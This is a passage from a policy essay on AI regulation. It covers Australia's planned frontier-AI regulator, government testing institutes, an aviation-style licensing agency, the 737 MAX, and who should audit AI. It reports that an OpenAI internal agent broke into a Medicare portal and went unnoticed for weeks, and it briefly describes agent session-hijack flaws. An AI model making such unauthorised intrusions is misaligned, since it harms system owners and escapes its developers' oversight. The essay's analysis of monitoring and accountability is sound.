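A strict deadline would have prevented only part of this delay. The EU's code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn of their model's involvement. If that rule had covered this incident, OpenAI would have had to report it by about August 17, more than three weeks earlier than it did. But the agent would still have gone unnoticed for nearly eight weeks. Reporting rules depend on good monitoring, because the deadline starts only after someone looks at what the agent did. The government also needs someone to receive urgent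 reports, since OpenAI's email took nine days to reach the officials responsible.

### What Australia plans

On November 10, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a safety regulator for frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists six duties. Companies would have to:

1. maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
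2. identify and reduce major risks from their models;
3. tell the government about cybersecurity incidents;
4. allow independent assessment of their models;
5. publish and maintain a safety and security framework;
6. keep up with standards as technology changes.

The first duty covers development, so it would apply to internal agents like the one that entered the Medicare portal. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the third duty would include "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with the developer's intentions. That is much broader than Illinois's incident rule, under which loss of control counts only if somebody is killed or hurt.

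Australia's AI Safety Institute, a government body, would carry out the outside assessments, so companies could not choose a lenient assessor. The Attorney-General's Department reports that the institute has already started testing frontier systems. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that breach their safety duties, refuse an independent check or fail to report an incident quickly.

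The institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and the government also hopes the new rules will attract AI investment. An assessor whose department wants a company to build data centres in Australia may feel pressure to assess it leniently. The planned law could reduce that pressure by letting the institute publish its findings without a minister's approval.

In October, an Australian parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies and giving security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer told the committee that the company supported mandatory incident reporting, and that new monitoring lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in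 a way it shouldn't. The monitoring is a change in practice, but OpenAI made it before Australia had any regulator, and nobody outside the company has confirmed how well it works.

### What Australia has not yet decided

None of the six duties is law. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported on November 10 that the government had not set the size of the penalties or a date for the bill, and would consult further first. In July the government had expected to introduce its AI legislation in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. The committee's final report in late November makes more than 40 recommendations and also covers a safety regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

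The bill will need a usable definition of a frontier company. Government documents refer to the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current capability, which leaves a company just behind the leaders unsure whether it is covered. The bill will also have to define "rapid" as a number of hours or days, and specify which models the institute can see and for how long.

It is unclear whether the Medicare breach broke Australian criminal law, since hacking offences usually require a person who intended the unauthorised access. A government review proposed considering a new "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model does harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company intended the agent to break in. The company's audit reports could then be used in court to show which steps it knew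 about but did not take.

The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not publish the findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) lists Services Australia among the agencies that took part, so the agency that missed the email for a day and a half helped to review the government's response. Security may justify keeping some of the findings secret, but secrecy leaves the public unable to judge whether the reviewers were frank about the government's mistakes.

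Australia also has limited leverage. A frontier company could delay a release there, or stay out altogether, and lose much less than it would by leaving the EU or the United States. Anna-Maria Arabia, who heads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, argues that the regulator will be effective only if Australia becomes part of the supply chain for frontier AI, for example by hosting the computers that train models. This would give the government more bargaining power, but it would also risk losing more investment if it regulated strictly.

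### Government testers without legal powers

Britain and the United States have government bodies that test frontier models by agreement. The UK AI Security Institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the American body access to major new models before and after release.

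These arrangements have led to useful fixes. In 2025 OpenAI reported that the American centre had found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them with a third flaw to take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

Cooperation also makes it easier to build expertise. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025, and companies have shared information with it that they might have resisted giving a regulator. The EU's AI Office has stronger legal powers but a much smaller evaluation unit. Ideally a regulator would have both legal powers and technical expertise, but giving the British institute legal powers might make companies less open with it.

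Testing by agreement is limited because neither body can demand access to a model, keep it off the market or make a company fix a fault. The agreements also focus mainly on models that companies plan to release, whereas the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents both involved internal agents. Both governments set up their institutes without new legislation, so a minister can change their purpose quickly, and both institutes lost the word "safety" from their names in 2025.

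### Amodei's case for an aviation-style agency

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants the US government to have a power that these institutes lack, the power to block a model's release. Axios describes his proposal as a Federal Aviation Administration for AI, a federal agency that would have this power from its first day. The standards body that Demis Hassabis proposed would start with voluntary reviews.

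The case for starting with compulsory powers rests on the harm that models could cause. Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman all warn that models could soon help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. A fine after such an attack would come too late, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. A company could also refuse a voluntary review.

A second argument is that the US government already delays models without a settled procedure, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. An agency with published tests, deadlines and a right of appeal would be more predictable for companies and harder for politicians to use against a company they dislike.

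A power to block releases makes d × S large in the adoption formula without any prosecution, because the company loses money every day it waits. But q stays low if the agency cannot tell a dangerous model from a safe one. A block would work best when a company has skipped a required test or failed to fix a known fault, because the agency could cite that specific failure.

The comparison with aviation also supports a broader power than the one Axios describes. An aircraft maker needs the FAA's permission to fly a prototype, long before an airline can buy the plane. An AI agency that worked the same way would set conditions for releases and also for risky internal tests, such as requiring developers to keep agents off the internet.

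### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down after a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time.

The FAA had full authority to refuse the plane a certificate, but it had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. It had delegated work this way, in some form, for decades. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the plane's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

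Boeing first described MCAS to the FAA as a limited system for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. During flight testing, Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently.

The employees who checked Boeing's work for the FAA depended on Boeing for their careers. A 2020 House committee investigation drew on a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

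Delegation does not fully explain why the FAA waited until after the second crash to ground the plane. After the first crash, the agency's own analysts estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA then had both the evidence and the authority to ground the plane, but it warned pilots and let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

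Delegation is also defensible. An expert committee that reviewed the system for the transportation secretary in January 2020 found it effective, and American airlines had no crash with mass casualties between February 2009 and January 2025. Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the people manufacturers choose for this work and barred companies from interfering with them.

An AI agency would also be tempted to delegate, because developers employ most of the experts and own the best testing tools. It could let developers run routine tests but should repeat some of them, particularly those a developer has a strong financial reason to pass.

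MCAS also shows why approval should apply to a particular version of a system. A developer might get approval for an agent that can only read documents, then later let it run code and use the internet. The agency would need a rule that such a change reopens the approval, and staff who understand the system well enough to recognise which changes matter.

### Whether auditors should be public or private

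Stein and colleagues give the most detailed account of who should do the checking. They compared nine auditing systems, mostly American, in fields including nuclear cybersecurity, aircraft, medical software and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing themselves when the risks were severe and poorly understood, audits were costly, and auditors needed sensitive information. They did less when there were thousands of products or companies to check.

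From this pattern the researchers derive three steps. A government first asks how critical an audit is, then who has or could efficiently build the skills, staff and access for it, and finally which kind of auditor fits both answers. Applied to advanced AI, this leads to a division of labour:

| Type of check | Recommended auditor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for severe risks that need deep access to a model | A public body or specialists it appoints | Methods are unsettled and the findings could help an attacker |
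| Standard benchmark tests through a model's ordinary interface | Private auditors under public oversight | Tests are cheap to repeat and reveal few secrets |
| Audits of how a company manages risk | Private auditors under public oversight | Other industries have done similar work for years |
| Most security audits | Private auditors under public oversight | Security firms have the skills, though the most sensitive work may need a public body |

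The EU's code lets developers choose the evaluators who test for the most severe risks. Stein and colleagues consider this suitable only when the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised. Australia's plan fits their advice better, since a public institute would do the testing.

The study's main weakness is that it describes who audits what without measuring whether the audits work. It assumes that a system works well when the type of auditor suits the type of risk. Aviation is one of its examples of heavy public involvement, and the 737 MAX was certified under that system. A public body can make the final decision and still rely on evidence it did not collect and may not understand.

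One argument for private auditors is that governments struggle to hire experts. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the capable people were in the government's plan for the new regulator. Private firms can expand faster, and several firms trying different methods may find faults that a single public laboratory would miss. A public body can also lose its budget or its independence after an election, as the recent cuts to the American audit regulator show.

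But private firms have a reason to be lenient if developers choose them, and they may not share what they learn. Stein and colleagues point out that in several industries, public bodies built knowledge through continued access, wrote it into standard guidelines and then handed more of the work to private auditors. This is a reason for governments to do the hardest AI tests at first, even if private firms take over many of them later.

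Stein and colleagues also suggest that public bodies keep a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies to call on at short notice. The AI Office could do this under its existing power to appoint independent experts. Its 36 evaluators could not test every frontier model for every risk, but they could choose the outside teams, decide what those teams test and repeat a sample of their work.
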